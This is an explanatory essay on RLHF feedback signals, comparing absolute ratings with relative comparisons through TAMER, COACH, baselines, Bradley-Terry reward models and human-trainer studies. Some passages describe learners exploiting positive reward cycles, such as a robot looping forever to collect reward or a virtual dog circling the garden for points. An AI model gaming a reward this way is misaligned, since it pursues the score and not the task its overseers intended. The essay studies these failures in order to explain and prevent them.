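# Absolute ratings and relative comparisons as signals for learning what people value

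## Scores, comparisons and how a learner uses them

A machine can learn a task from people's judgments of its behaviour, without anyone writing a formula that defines success. A person watches a robot or reads a language model's answer, then scores it, gives it a thumbs-up or chooses between two attempts. The learning system then changes its behaviour to get better judgments. Engineers have used this method on robots and game-playing programs, and most widely on language models such as those behind ChatGPT, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

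The method can lead to *unlearning*, in which feedback meant as approval makes a behaviour less likely. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes a small wheeled robot whose trainer had given it many quick rewards for staying put. When the trainer later rewarded it only once for staying, the robot drove forward, although the trainer meant approval both times.

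### Asking for a judgment and reading it

An *absolute rating* is a judgment of one item by itself on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7 or good/bad. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a typical scale for a language model's answers, from 1 for an incorrect or unhelpful answer to 5 for one that is correct, clear and notably helpful. A 3 means "acceptable, but nothing special". A treat for a dog and a thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply are also absolute ratings, on very short scales. A *comparison* is a judgment of which of two or more items is better, without a score for any of them.

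A number can record either an absolute rating or a relative comparison. According to Lambert, the most common way to collect comparisons is a scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The software may store the choice as a number from 1 to 5, but a 2 means only that A is somewhat better than B, and both may be wrong.

In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) distinguish absolute feedback, which assigns a value to one target, from relative feedback, which orders several targets as better, worse or equal. They acknowledge that the distinction can blur, since someone who judges a series of attempts could be comparing each one with those that came before. They still count feedback as relative only when the person explicitly contrasts the attempts in a shared context. This rule is workable for classifying interfaces,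 but it leaves open what the person had in mind when giving a supposedly absolute score.

People often conflate how to ask for a judgment with what the learner does with the reply. Metz and colleagues distinguish the two. In their account, an interface yields a raw measurement, such as a slider position, and a translation step turns it into a value for training. For sliders and buttons, most existing work assumes that this translation is trivial and uses the raw number unchanged.

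Developers can ask for scores and then train on comparisons derived from them. The UltraFeedback team, for example, collected language-model answers with scores from GPT-4, then paired the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with a lower-scoring one. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this sort of pairing an "algorithmic choice", because nothing in the raw feedback forces it. Subtracting one score from another removes anything that shifted all the scores for the same prompt equally, such as a rater's harsh mood. But the paper also shows that for some problems the differences give noisier estimates than the scores themselves.

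Algorithms for training robots can also interpret a trainer's answers to the same question differently. MacGlashan and colleagues tried two algorithms with a game controller whose buttons sent +1, +4 or −1. TAMER, the older one, treats a +1 as a sample of the reward that the action deserves, and chooses the action with the highest estimated reward. COACH, which they developed, treats a +1 as a sign that the action was better than the robot's current way of behaving, and makes that action more likely.

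### Policy, value, advantage and baseline

A *policy* is the learner's current rule for choosing actions or answers. It is usually a set of probabilities, such as staying with probability 0.8 and moving with probability 0.2 in a given situation. A *reward* is the number the learner receives after acting. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, formally defines the learner's aim as finding a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards.

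*Value* is a forecast of that sum, and it comes in two versions. V(s) is the total reward to expect from situation s onwards if the learner follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the total to expect if the learner first takes action a and follows its policy after that. (Writers on AI also use "value" for a moral principle, and Lambert complains that papers on human feedback do not always keep the two senses apart.) The *advantage* of an action is the difference between the two forecasts:

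A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In words, it is how much better the action is than what the learner would do on average under its current policy.

If a language model answers one question and then stops, Q is the score its answer gets, say out of ten. Suppose that half the time the model gives answer X, which scores 7, and the other half it gives other answers, which average 3. Then V = 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 3 = 5, so X has an advantage of 7 − 5 = +2 and the other answers have an average advantage of −2. Advantages always average to zero when each is weighted by the policy's probability of taking that action. A convergence proof for a variant of COACH, in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), relies on this fact.

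An answer's advantage changes whenever the policy changes. If the model learns to give X nine times in ten, V rises to 6.6 and the advantage of X shrinks to +0.4, although X itself is unchanged and still scores 7. If the model instead learns to give a 9-point answer half the time and X the other half, V is 8 and the advantage of X is −1.

A *baseline* is the expected reward that a learner subtracts from the reward it receives before updating. V is the natural choice, but the learner has to estimate it, for example by keeping a running average of past rewards. In REINFORCE, a classic learning algorithm, the baseline enters like this:

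change in policy = learning rate × (reward − baseline) × direction that makes the action more likely

A positive number in the brackets makes the action more likely next time, and a negative number makes it less likely.

### One score, three readings

Suppose the model's policy depends on a single adjustable number θ, and the probability of giving X is σ(θ). Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. At θ = 0 the probability of X is one half, as above. The model gives X, and a rater scores it 7. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single update then has one of these results:

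| How the learner reads the 7 | Number in the update | Probability of X afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| As a reward of 7 | +7 | 58.7% |
| Against an expected score of 5 | +2 | 52.5% |
| Against a rival that scored 9 | −2 | 47.5% |

The last row follows REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, as Lambert describes it. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the baseline for each answer is the average score of the others. With two answers, scored 7 and 9, the baseline for the 7 is 9. The 9 here is one of the model's rare good answers. The rater's opinion of X is the same in all three rows, but in the last row the model becomes less likely to repeat X.

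In the long run, the three readings push θ in the same direction. Without a baseline, θ moves in proportion to 7 × 0.5 = +3.5 when X comes up, and to 3 × (−0.5) = −1.5 on average when something else does. Since each happens half the time, the average push is +1. With a baseline of 5, the two figures are 2 × 0.5 = +1 and (−2) × (−0.5) = +1, so the average is still +1, but the updates vary much less. This is the usual reason for using a baseline. Lambert explains that it reduces the variance of the updates without changing their average, as long as it does not depend on the action being evaluated. The leave-one-out method also meets this condition, because the rival is a random draw from the same policy and scores 5 on average.

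So if every answer has a stable score and the learner samples widely from its own policy, all three readings favour X on average. The choice of reading matters much more when the learner has only a few scores, or when the rival answers come from a better source than its own policy. It also matters when the person's scores drift with the learner's recent behaviour.

### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

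Training a language model takes far more judgments than people can supply, so developers usually train a *reward model* on human judgments and use it to score new behaviour in people's place. Liu, Shi and Sun's (2026) survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not Lambert's book of the same title), describes the usual three steps. First, developers fine-tune the language model on good answers that people have written. Next, they collect people's comparisons of the model's own answers and train a reward model on those comparisons. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to shift the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

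The survey's argument for collecting comparisons is that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. This is a good reason not to rely on written examples alone, but it isn't a reason to prefer comparisons to scores, since scoring an answer doesn't require writing one either.

Training a reward model on human scores is straightforward. Developers adjust the model until its outputs are close to the scores people gave, usually by minimising the squared error, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. Fitting a reward model to single scores in this way is called *pointwise training*. *Pairwise training* fits it to differences or choices between two answers to the same prompt. A choice does not give the model a number to match, so training on choices requires an assumption about how hidden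 scores produce them.

The standard assumption is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. The chance of A beating B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A has a score of 3 and B a score of 1, the difference is 2 and A wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88. With a difference of 1 the probability is 0.73, and with equal scores it is one half. The difference between two scores in this model therefore determines the odds that people prefer one to the other, rather than how many points apart a rater would place them on a ten-point scale. With a difference of 2, people prefer A about 7.4 times for each time they prefer B.

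Training infers the scores from people's choices. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the choice people made. In the example, the penalty is 0.13 if they chose A and 2.13 if they chose B, and training adjusts the two scores much more in the second case. The formula uses only the gap between the scores, so 9 and 7 would fit these choices exactly as well as 3 and 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

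Once trained, though, the reward model scores each answer individually. The reinforcement learning step uses that score as a reward and typically subtracts a baseline from it. A judgment that began as a comparison can therefore become a score, and then a difference between that score and a baseline the original judge never saw.

### Where the zero lies

In a REINFORCE-style update, there is a neutral score that leaves the learner's behaviour unchanged. If the learner uses raw scores from 1 to 7 as rewards, the neutral score is zero, which is off the scale. Every score, even a 1, then makes the answer more likely in that update, and a bad answer becomes less likely overall only because better answers gain more. If the learner subtracts the score it expects, that expected score becomes the neutral one, and it rises as the learner improves. In leave-one-out training with two answers, the neutral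 score for each answer is the other answer's score.

The people who give feedback also have a *reference point*, a level against which they judge whether a reward or an item is good or bad. Some interfaces are designed to fix this point. In one experiment, MacGlashan and colleagues gave trainers a slider that ran from punishment to praise, with "Do Nothing" at the zero-point, and in COACH an absence of feedback leaves the policy unchanged. Lambert's five-point scale has no marked zero-point. A 3 on it could encourage a learner that usually gets a 2 and discourage one that usually gets a 4, though the rater may have meant neither. Anyone who builds a learner on scores has to set, explicitly or by default, which score means "do this no more and no less than now".

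## When a reward weakens the behaviour it follows

The robot that drove off after a reward was a TurtleBot, a low wheeled base with a Kinect camera. Every 33 milliseconds it chose one of five actions: go forward, go backward, turn clockwise, turn anticlockwise or do nothing. MacGlashan and colleagues put a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top in front of it and taught it how to respond to each. The trainer, a co-author, used a Nintendo Wii controller whose buttons sent +1, +4 or −1. Presses in quick succession added up to one larger number.

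### What TAMER and COACH do with a number

Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER in 2008, and Lambert counts it among the first methods that resemble modern RLHF. It relies on an assumption that Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, state openly: the trainer has a hidden function in mind that gives each action in each situation a number. TAMER tries to estimate this function. After each piece of feedback it computes an error, which Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, write as the feedback received minus the feedback predicted. It then moves its estimate part of the way towards the new number:

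new estimate = old estimate + step size × (feedback − old estimate)

With a step size of 1, the estimate moves all the way to the latest feedback, and with a step size of 0.1 it moves a tenth of the way. TAMER then takes the action with the highest estimate, without adding up rewards over future steps, on the assumption that the trainer has already taken the action's consequences into account. Warnell and colleagues used a neural network as TAMER's estimator, and after 15 minutes of feedback the system played the Atari game Bowling better than people did.

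COACH does not predict the feedback. Leaving aside delays and memory, its update is the REINFORCE formula with the trainer's number in place of "reward − baseline". If the trainer judges each action against what the robot usually does, the number is already an advantage, so the learner does not need to subtract a baseline.

MacGlashan and colleagues tried to teach the TurtleBot five behaviours. With COACH it learned all five, each in under two minutes. With TAMER it learned the three simpler ones: following the ball, hiding from it, and approaching it when far but backing away when near. It failed at the two that combined earlier lessons. In one of these, the robot had to travel back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, but after the trainer taught it what to do at the cylinder, it had forgotten some of what it knew about the ball and drifted off course.

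The other failure came from how far back in time TAMER applied feedback, so it is not evidence about absolute and relative feedback. The trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then pressed +4 to reinforce the whole trip. In COACH, the credit that a +4 gave to earlier actions took nearly four minutes to fall by half, compared with less than half a second for the other buttons. TAMER applied feedback only to actions from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier, so it could not reward a whole trip.

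To isolate the forgetting, MacGlashan and colleagues built a simpler test. The robot was to stay still whenever it could see the ball, and to go forward if it could see only the cylinder. The trainer first showed it the ball alone and used many rapid presses to reward it for staying, which added up to a large reward. The trainer then showed it the cylinder alone and rewarded it for going forward. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. They report that TAMER did this consistently. Their explanation is that "a positive reward can be a negative influence if it is less than expected".

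### The unlearning in numbers

Suppose that, with both objects in view, TAMER's estimate is 5 for staying and 3 for moving forward. The robot stays, and the trainer presses +1 once. With a step size of 0.6, the new estimate for staying is 5 + 0.6 × (1 − 5) = 2.6, which is below the estimate for moving forward, so the robot moves forward.

For any step size α, the estimate after this reward is 5 − 4α. It falls below 3 when α is greater than 0.5. The general condition for one reward r to change the robot's choice, when r is lower than the estimate for moving, is:

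step size > (estimate for staying − estimate for moving) / (estimate for staying − r)

A close rival makes the switch much easier. If the estimate for moving were 4.5, a step size above 0.125 would be enough.

Smaller steps only delay the problem if the trainer keeps giving the same weak reward. After n rewards of 1, the estimate for staying is 1 + 4 × (1 − α)ⁿ. With a step size of 0.2, it drops below 3 at the fourth reward, and with a step size of 0.1, at the seventh. But if each new reward were 4, the estimate would settle at 4 and the robot would keep staying. So for the robot to switch, the reward has to be lower than the estimate for the next-best action, not just lower than expected.

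The trainer can correct this. If the robot moves and the trainer presses −1, the estimate for moving falls from 3 to 0.6, and staying is the best option again at 2.6. But the trainer has to teach the same lesson twice, which matches what MacGlashan and colleagues saw in their longer sessions with TAMER.

Saying nothing might have been safer than praise. In the version of TAMER described in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, the learner skips the update whenever the feedback is zero, so with silence the estimate for staying would have remained at 5.

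In COACH, the same +1 makes staying more likely whatever rewards came before, because the number is positive. By contrast, a learner that uses a baseline will expect about 5 if it has nearly always stayed and received about 5 for doing so. When it then receives 1, it computes 1 − 5 = −4 and makes staying less likely.

This learner judges rewards relatively but still misreads the trainer, so judging relatively is not enough by itself. If the trainer pressed once to mean "good, though I expected no less by now", the trainer had already allowed for the robot's progress, and the learner allowed for it again. In the notation of the previous section, an absolute rating corresponds to Q and a judgment against expectation to Q − V. Subtracting V from that judgment gives Q − 2V, which counts the expectation twice.

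### One comparison, made by one party

Either the person or the learner should compare the behaviour with what the learner usually does, and only one of them. There are four combinations:

| | Learner treats the number as a score and makes its own comparison | Learner treats the number as a finished comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Person gives an absolute rating | Works, if the person's standards hold steady | Nobody compares. If every score is positive, mediocre behaviour gets stronger |
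| Person judges against expectation | Both compare. Weak praise can make good behaviour less likely | Works, if the person has a fair idea of what the learner usually does |

TAMER and the learner with a baseline both treat the number as a score. TAMER compares that score with its estimate for that particular action, and the other learner compares it with its average reward. COACH treats the number as the result of a comparison the person has already made.

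The harm from comparing twice is easy to overstate, because subtracting the same amount for every action, whether V or 2V, leaves COACH's average update unchanged. Suppose a robot stays 90% of the time and a fault in its baseline subtracts an extra 4 from every reward. Each time the robot stays, the fault pushes its policy away from staying by 0.4 (−4 × 0.1 = −0.4). Each time it moves, the fault pushes the policy back towards staying by 3.6 (−4 × (−0.9) = +3.6). Since the robot stays nine times as often as it moves, the pushes cancel on average.

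The pushes cancel only if the robot sometimes moves and then learns from moving. A learner that always takes its most probable action never receives the +3.6. Neither does a learner that skips moments without feedback, if the trainer doesn't react when the robot moves. In both cases the small pushes away from staying add up with nothing to offset them.

For this to happen, the baseline also has to be out of date. If a trainer judged against expectation from the beginning, the rewards would average about zero. A baseline learned from them would also be about zero, and subtracting it would change nothing. In the example, if the trainer keeps giving 1, the running average falls from 5 towards 1 and the penalty disappears. The danger is greatest when a trainer is generous early on and sparing later, as in the stay/forward test. A baseline computed afresh from each group of answers, as in some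 language-model training, cannot go out of date in this way.

### When every score is positive

The opposite mismatch arises when a person gives absolute ratings and the learner treats them as comparisons already made. Every rating on a scale from 1 to 7 is positive, so even a mediocre answer is reinforced. The learner then becomes more likely to give that answer again, and a better one can overtake it only if the learner happens to try it.

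Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied this effect in a game with two options, one paying 1 and the other 0. They used a baseline of −1, so the learner received +2 for the good option and +1 for the bad one. They call such a learner "committal" because it strengthens whatever it has just done. Out of 100 runs of 200 steps each, 5%, 14% or 22% ended up stuck on the bad option, with the percentage rising as the step size increased. In this game, a baseline between 0 and 1 would have solved the problem, because the learner would have received a negative value for the bad option.

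In a second game, with three options paying 1, 0.7 and 0, the learner began with about a 0.6% chance of choosing the best one. Some runs settled permanently on the option paying 0.7 when the baseline was too low. With V as the baseline, all 15 runs that Chung and colleagues plotted moved towards the best option.

These results come from natural policy gradient, a method that makes very large updates when the learner takes an action it rarely takes. Chung and colleagues prove that with the ordinary policy gradient, the learner converges on the good option in the two-option game. All-positive scores therefore create a risk of locking in mediocre behaviour, whose size depends on the algorithm and on how widely the learner explores. Chung and colleagues also show that the risk goes away if the learner tries every action often enough.

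A baseline that is too high keeps turning the learner away from what it has just done, which slows learning but makes the learner less likely to get stuck on one behaviour. This can happen when a robot subtracts a baseline from feedback that is already relative. A person watching may find this mistake more alarming than using absolute ratings with no baseline, because they can see praise making the robot less likely to repeat what it did. Leaving out the baseline looks fine from one reward to the next, but it can do more lasting damage because the learner may commit too early to a behaviour that happened to be rewarded. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) suggests that a baseline may help more by curbing this early commitment than by reducing the variance of the updates.

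A learner like COACH can cope with absolute ratings if their zero point is well chosen. MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH in a grid world with a simulated trainer. Regardless of how well the learner was doing, the trainer gave +5 for reaching the goal, +1 for any other correct move, −1 for entering a cell the learner should avoid, and 0 otherwise. COACH still performed well, only slightly worse than TAMER, presumably because ordinary wrong moves earned nothing and bad ones were penalised.

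### Why praise fades

An action's advantage shrinks as the learner takes it more often, so a trainer who gives advantages as feedback has to give less and less praise as the learner improves. MacGlashan and colleagues show that the praise falls to zero as the probability of the action approaches 1. For example, if staying is worth 5 and moving is worth 3, the advantage of staying is 2 × (1 − p), where p is the probability of staying. This advantage is +1 at p = 0.5, +0.2 at p = 0.9 and +0.02 at p = 0.99.

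With COACH, a trainer can ignore behaviour the robot has mastered, because silence leaves the policy unchanged. The trainer doesn't need to announce that training is over. TAMER, though, treats fading praise as a drop in the trainer's opinion of that behaviour.

Feedback that compares an action with the learner's current behaviour can mislead TAMER even when the trainer makes no mistakes. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 3 and 5, and the learner almost always picks the worst. Its expected reward is about 1, so a perfectly informed trainer subtracts that from each action's value and gives +2 for the middle action and +4 for the best. TAMER stores both numbers and switches to the best action. Suppose it now takes that action 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, to explore. Its expected reward has risen to 4.7, so the best action now gets only +0.3. With a step size of 0.6,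 TAMER's estimate for the best action drops from 4 to 1.78. Its estimate for the middle action is still 2, from when that action was an improvement, so TAMER switches to it. Once TAMER takes the middle action 90% of the time, that action gets 0, its estimate falls to 0.8, and TAMER switches back to the best action.

The E-COACH paper, which examines COACH's convergence, argues that TAMER should cope with advantage feedback if it can keep up with the changes, because the action with the highest advantage at any moment is the right one to pick. The three-action example shows that this condition is hard to meet, because TAMER has to compare estimates from different stages of its learning, with no record of when it formed each one.

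MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which human trainers praised less over time, but concede that the trainers may just have been tired. Their own experiment with a virtual dog is better evidence, because people rewarded or punished the same step depending on how the dog had behaved before.

### An advantage mistaken for a reward

Knox, who co-created TAMER, later studied a related confusion in learning from comparisons, in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023). When people choose between two short clips of behaviour, standard methods assume that they prefer the clip in which the learner collected more reward. Knox and colleagues think people are more likely to prefer the clip that comes closer to the best possible behaviour. In one of their examples, the learner loses a point at every step and both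 clips last two steps, so both total −2. In one clip the learner makes no mistakes. In the other it ends up two steps farther from the goal than it started, so it has lost four points compared with the best it could have done. Under the standard assumption, the clips are equally good, though nearly anyone would prefer the first.

If people do choose in this way, a reward model trained on their choices learns the *optimal advantage* rather than rewards. The optimal advantage is how much worse an action is than the best one available. Unlike the advantage in COACH, which compares an action with the learner's current policy, it does not fade as the learner improves. It is 0 for the best action in each situation and negative for every other action.

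Developers then use the learned function as a reward, which does no harm if the function is exactly right. The highest total a learner can get from any situation is 0, and it gets this by always taking an action with the value 0, which is the correct behaviour. It also learns faster than it would from the true reward, because the reward at each step immediately shows whether the action was a mistake. The further training wastes some computation, though, since the learner could have picked the highest-valued action without it.

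The learned function can cause problems when it is only approximately right. Comparisons between clips of equal length depend only on differences in value, so they cannot rule out an extra 0.1 on the value of every step. That extra can change what the learner should do in a task whose length varies. If a few moves bring a robot back to where it started, and their learned values add up to +0.1, the robot can repeat them forever and collect an unlimited total, so it never finishes the task. If every such loop has a negative total, the robot does best by ending the task, even when the task should continue.

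Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 runs across 90 small grid worlds, using computer-generated choices. They compared a learner that used the function as a reward with one that simply took the highest-valued action. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the difference was in the direction expected from the loops, and in the other two both learners were close to perfect. So the confusion is usually harmless, but when it matters, it biases the learner towards stopping too early or never stopping. Adding training clips that continue after the end of the task, with a reward of 0 for each extra step, brought the highest value in each situation closer to zero, but not all the way.

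The paper also suggests why the confusion has done little visible damage in chatbots. The training methods behind ChatGPT and Llama 2 treat each reply as a complete task. The learner looks for the reply with the highest value and never adds up values over a conversation, so the code would be the same whether those values are rewards or optimal advantages. If developers added them up over many turns, an arbitrary constant in the reward model could favour dragging a conversation out or cutting it short.

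This mistake is milder than the TurtleBot's. When a learner in a single-step task subtracts its average optimal advantage, the level of the best possible behaviour cancels out. This leaves Q − V, the ordinary advantage, so the expectation is counted only once. The TurtleBot's problem came from combining a new number with an estimate based on numbers of a different size.

### How well the claim has held up

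The robot study is weak evidence by itself. MacGlashan and colleagues call its results qualitative and don't report how many trials they ran for the stay/forward test. The trainer was a co-author who knew both algorithms and used training strategies that suit COACH, and the test was designed to show the problem. It shows that the failure can occur on a real robot, but not how often it would happen with ordinary trainers. It also doesn't show that the trainer's single press was a relative judgment. Someone who pressed five times in excitement and later once out of habit would have caused the same failure. TAMER needs the size of the feedback to mean the same thing throughout, and people can be inconsistent without comparing anything.

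The simulations in the same paper are weaker support than they appear. MacGlashan and colleagues ran each algorithm 99 times in the grid world with feedback equal to the learner's current advantage. COACH did best, and 29% of the TAMER runs showed no improvement in 100 attempts at the task. These runs show that TAMER can do badly with advantage feedback. But the simplified TAMER they used added a fraction of each reward to its estimate without first subtracting the old estimate from the reward. Under that rule, a positive reward can only raise an estimate, so the poor results must have a cause other than the unlearning seen on the robot.

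Many learning problems discount later rewards, so that a point now is worth more than a point later. The original COACH ignores this discount, and E-COACH, from 2021, corrects for it by scaling down later updates. In an example from the E-COACH paper, going left gives 4 points and then 10, while going right gives 10 at once. Left is better only if a point on the next step is worth more than 0.6 of a point now, but COACH prefers left regardless.

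E-COACH provably converges under three kinds of feedback: the reward for each step, a 1 for the action the trainer wanted and a 0 for anything else, and the advantage. Convergence here means reaching a policy that small changes cannot improve or, in unlucky cases, a saddle point, where progress stalls. In the paper's own grid world, with ten runs per algorithm, E-COACH did well under all three, while TAMER did poorly with step-by-step rewards and had difficulty with advantages. The proofs give some reason to think that a learner like COACH can work without being told in advance which kind of feedback it will get. However, they assume that the trainer follows one rule consistently. Someone who rewards staying with a burst of presses and later with one press follows none of the three, so the proofs do not settle the stay/forward case. COACH gets that case right because its update rule strengthens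 an action after any positive number.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports the nearest thing to a follow-up experiment with human trainers. It compares Deep COACH, a neural-network version of COACH, with Deep TAMER and the original COACH. Two of the authors trained the learner to walk to a gold block or patrol the edge of a room in Minecraft. Deep COACH learned both tasks within 15 minutes and from fewer than a hundred pieces of feedback. The trainers gave less feedback as behaviour improved, and most of it was negative. Both Deep COACH and Deep TAMER sometimes forgot what they had learned. Deep COACH nearly always recovered, but in some trials Deep TAMER never did.

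This resembles the TurtleBot case, but the cause was probably different. The Minecraft trainers could send only +1 or −1. An estimate fitted to those numbers should settle between them, so a +1 would rarely be less than expected. Arumugam and colleagues attribute Deep COACH's lapses to its retraining on stored experience, a known source of forgetting in neural networks. They also noticed Deep TAMER turning back and forth on the spot because it credited the same feedback to opposite turns. Giving praise a fixed size, so that repeated presses don't add up, may be a simple way to protect learners like TAMER from rewards that fall below the estimate.

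In the Minecraft study, the original COACH could also become "locked" into repeating one action, and no amount of feedback would shift it. Arumugam and colleagues suspected that its simple policy could not handle such complex images. Their version, Deep COACH, includes a term that keeps its action probabilities from becoming too extreme, which makes the learner more responsive to correction. They left a study with non-expert trainers to future work, as did *CANDERE-COACH* (2024), which filters out mistaken feedback and copes with up to 40% of it being wrong. The feedback errors in that study are random, however, whereas a trainer whose standards rise makes errors that all go in one direction.

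No study in this line repeats the stay/forward test with independent trainers, and Michael Littman co-authored the original paper as well as Deep COACH and E-COACH. The idea behind the test has still become standard. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to any signal defined relative to the learner's current competence, which it describes as closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward. That follows from the definitions, but the survey adds no experiments on how people give feedback.

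The best recent data come from *GUIDE* (2024), a system that went back to treating feedback as a reward. It lets people rate a game-playing agent continuously from −1 to 1 and trains a model to imitate their ratings, so that training can continue after they leave. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) re-examined the ratings of 50 people who had used the system. They found pairs of nearly identical moments, at least 100 time steps apart, that the same person had scored very differently. They attribute this to people rewarding exploration at first and expecting results later. The mismatched scores alone could equally come from inattention or slow reactions.

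Their remedy was to compare only scores given close together. They took ten consecutive clips, covering five seconds, and turned the scores into comparisons, counting two clips as equal if their scores were less than 5% of the scale apart. They trained a reward model on these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. If the person's expectation, V, is the same for both clips, it cancels: (Q₁ − V) − (Q₂ − V) = Q₁ − Q₂. The difference is therefore the same whether the scores were absolute or relative. The cancellation is only approximate, because the agent may have moved into a more or less promising position within those five seconds.

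With the 15 people who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests, this method beat GUIDE's imitation of raw scores in all three games. It did worse when Ji and Chen removed the five-second limit, which supports their view that standards drift and that the gains did not come only from having more training pairs. With all 50 people, it fell slightly behind GUIDE in one game, a treasure hunt, but combining all 50 people's reward models by vote restored the advantage. Comparing neighbouring scores corrects for a drifting standard but not for careless scoring from one second to the next.

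## What people mean by praise and punishment when they teach

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH around the premise that trainers judge an action against what the learner has been doing. They tested this by asking people to train a virtual dog.

### The same step after different histories

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They had to teach the dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. Before training began, they learned whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and they saw examples. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs took a longer route than necessary around them, and good dogs took the shortest route around them. After every step, participants set a slider between −50 and 50, with labels for an electric shock, scolding, "Do Nothing" (at zero),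 praise and treats.

Each dog made three trips from the same starting square. On the first two it took the route that matched its label, and on the third every dog took the alright route. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the three groups' feedback on the first step of the third trip, because that step was the same in every group.

| Dog's behaviour on the first two trips | Mean feedback for the same step | Median | Exact advantage (invented example) |
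|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | +6 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 0 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | −4 |

The last column shows 6 minus the value of the dog's usual route, assuming the bad route is worth 0, the alright route 6 and the good route 10.

People tended to reward the step after bad behaviour and punish it after alright or good behaviour, whereas a trainer with a fixed score for each step would have given the same feedback in all three groups. The bad group differed clearly from each of the others (p < 0.01). The evidence that its average was positive is weaker, because the result was significant in a one-sided test but would not have been in a two-sided one. Its mean is also well below its median, so some participants must have punished the step quite hard. The paper does not state how many people took part.

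So feedback depends on past behaviour, but it does not match an exact advantage. The advantage is zero for a dog that repeats its usual behaviour, yet these dogs got the harshest feedback. The advantage should be lowest after good behaviour, but the good group got less harsh feedback on average than the alright group, although this difference was not statistically reliable. People may have compared the dog with what they thought it should have learned by then, since many had presumably punished the same detour twice already. Or, because the dog was supposed to be fast, they may have treated any detour as a mistake and been more lenient only with dogs that had been walking through the green.

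The design also does not show what people were comparing the step with. Someone who has just scolded a dog several times may find the next harmless step good by contrast, even if a different dog takes it. Switching to a new dog before the third trip would have tested whether this happens.

A study with a real robot arm gives some support to the idea that people hold better learners to a higher standard. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise an arm that placed coloured shapes in matching holes, and to push it towards the right hole when they saw fit. For half of them, the arm headed for the right hole in 75% of its 64 attempts, and for the other half in 25%. People let more of the incompetent arm's mistakes pass and made more unnecessary corrections to the competent one. The researchers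 had expected people to trust the competent arm and miss its mistakes.

Effort may explain part of this, since the incompetent arm needed 48 corrections and the competent one only 16. Either way, many learning methods treat the absence of a correction as approval, so they would be wrong most often with the robot that needs the most correction.

### An incentive or a message

Parents who give a child candy for using the toilet may intend it as an incentive to do so again, or as a message that using the toilet was the right thing to do. Ho, Littman and colleagues turned these into rival hypotheses about how people teach in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015). Ho, Cushman and colleagues reanalysed the early experiments and added several more in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), where they call the hypotheses *feedback as reinforcement*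 and *feedback as communication*.

If the lesson is a single action, such as pressing a lever, both hypotheses predict the same feedback. Their predictions differ when a task takes several steps, because a learner that seeks rewards adds them up over time. It may find a *positive reward cycle*, a loop of actions that returns it to where it started with a net gain. A teacher has to avoid creating such loops if the feedback is meant as an incentive, but not if it only marks steps as right or wrong.

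Ho and colleagues designed a task to reveal the difference. A dog starts in the bottom-left corner of a three-by-three grid and should walk to its house in the top-right corner without entering the garden, which covers four of the tiles. The path runs up the left side and along the top, so the correct sequence is up, up, right, right.

Suppose a teacher gives +0.5 (praise) for each correct move, −0.5 (scolding) for each wrong one and +1 (treats) for entering the house. Leaving the garden counts as correct. The dog can then do this:

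| Move | Feedback | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Up the path | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Up the path | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| Right, along the path | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Down, into the garden | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Down, still in the garden | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left, back onto the path | +0.5 | 1.0 |

The dog is back at the start and has gained one point. Going straight home earns 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 and ends the day. One loop beforehand raises the total to 3.5 and ten loops raise it to 12.5, so a patient dog that only wants rewards never goes in. A shorter loop that cuts back through one garden tile also earns +1 and takes only four steps. With these numbers, the dog goes home only if it is quite impatient, valuing a reward one step later at less than about 0.83 of the same reward now.

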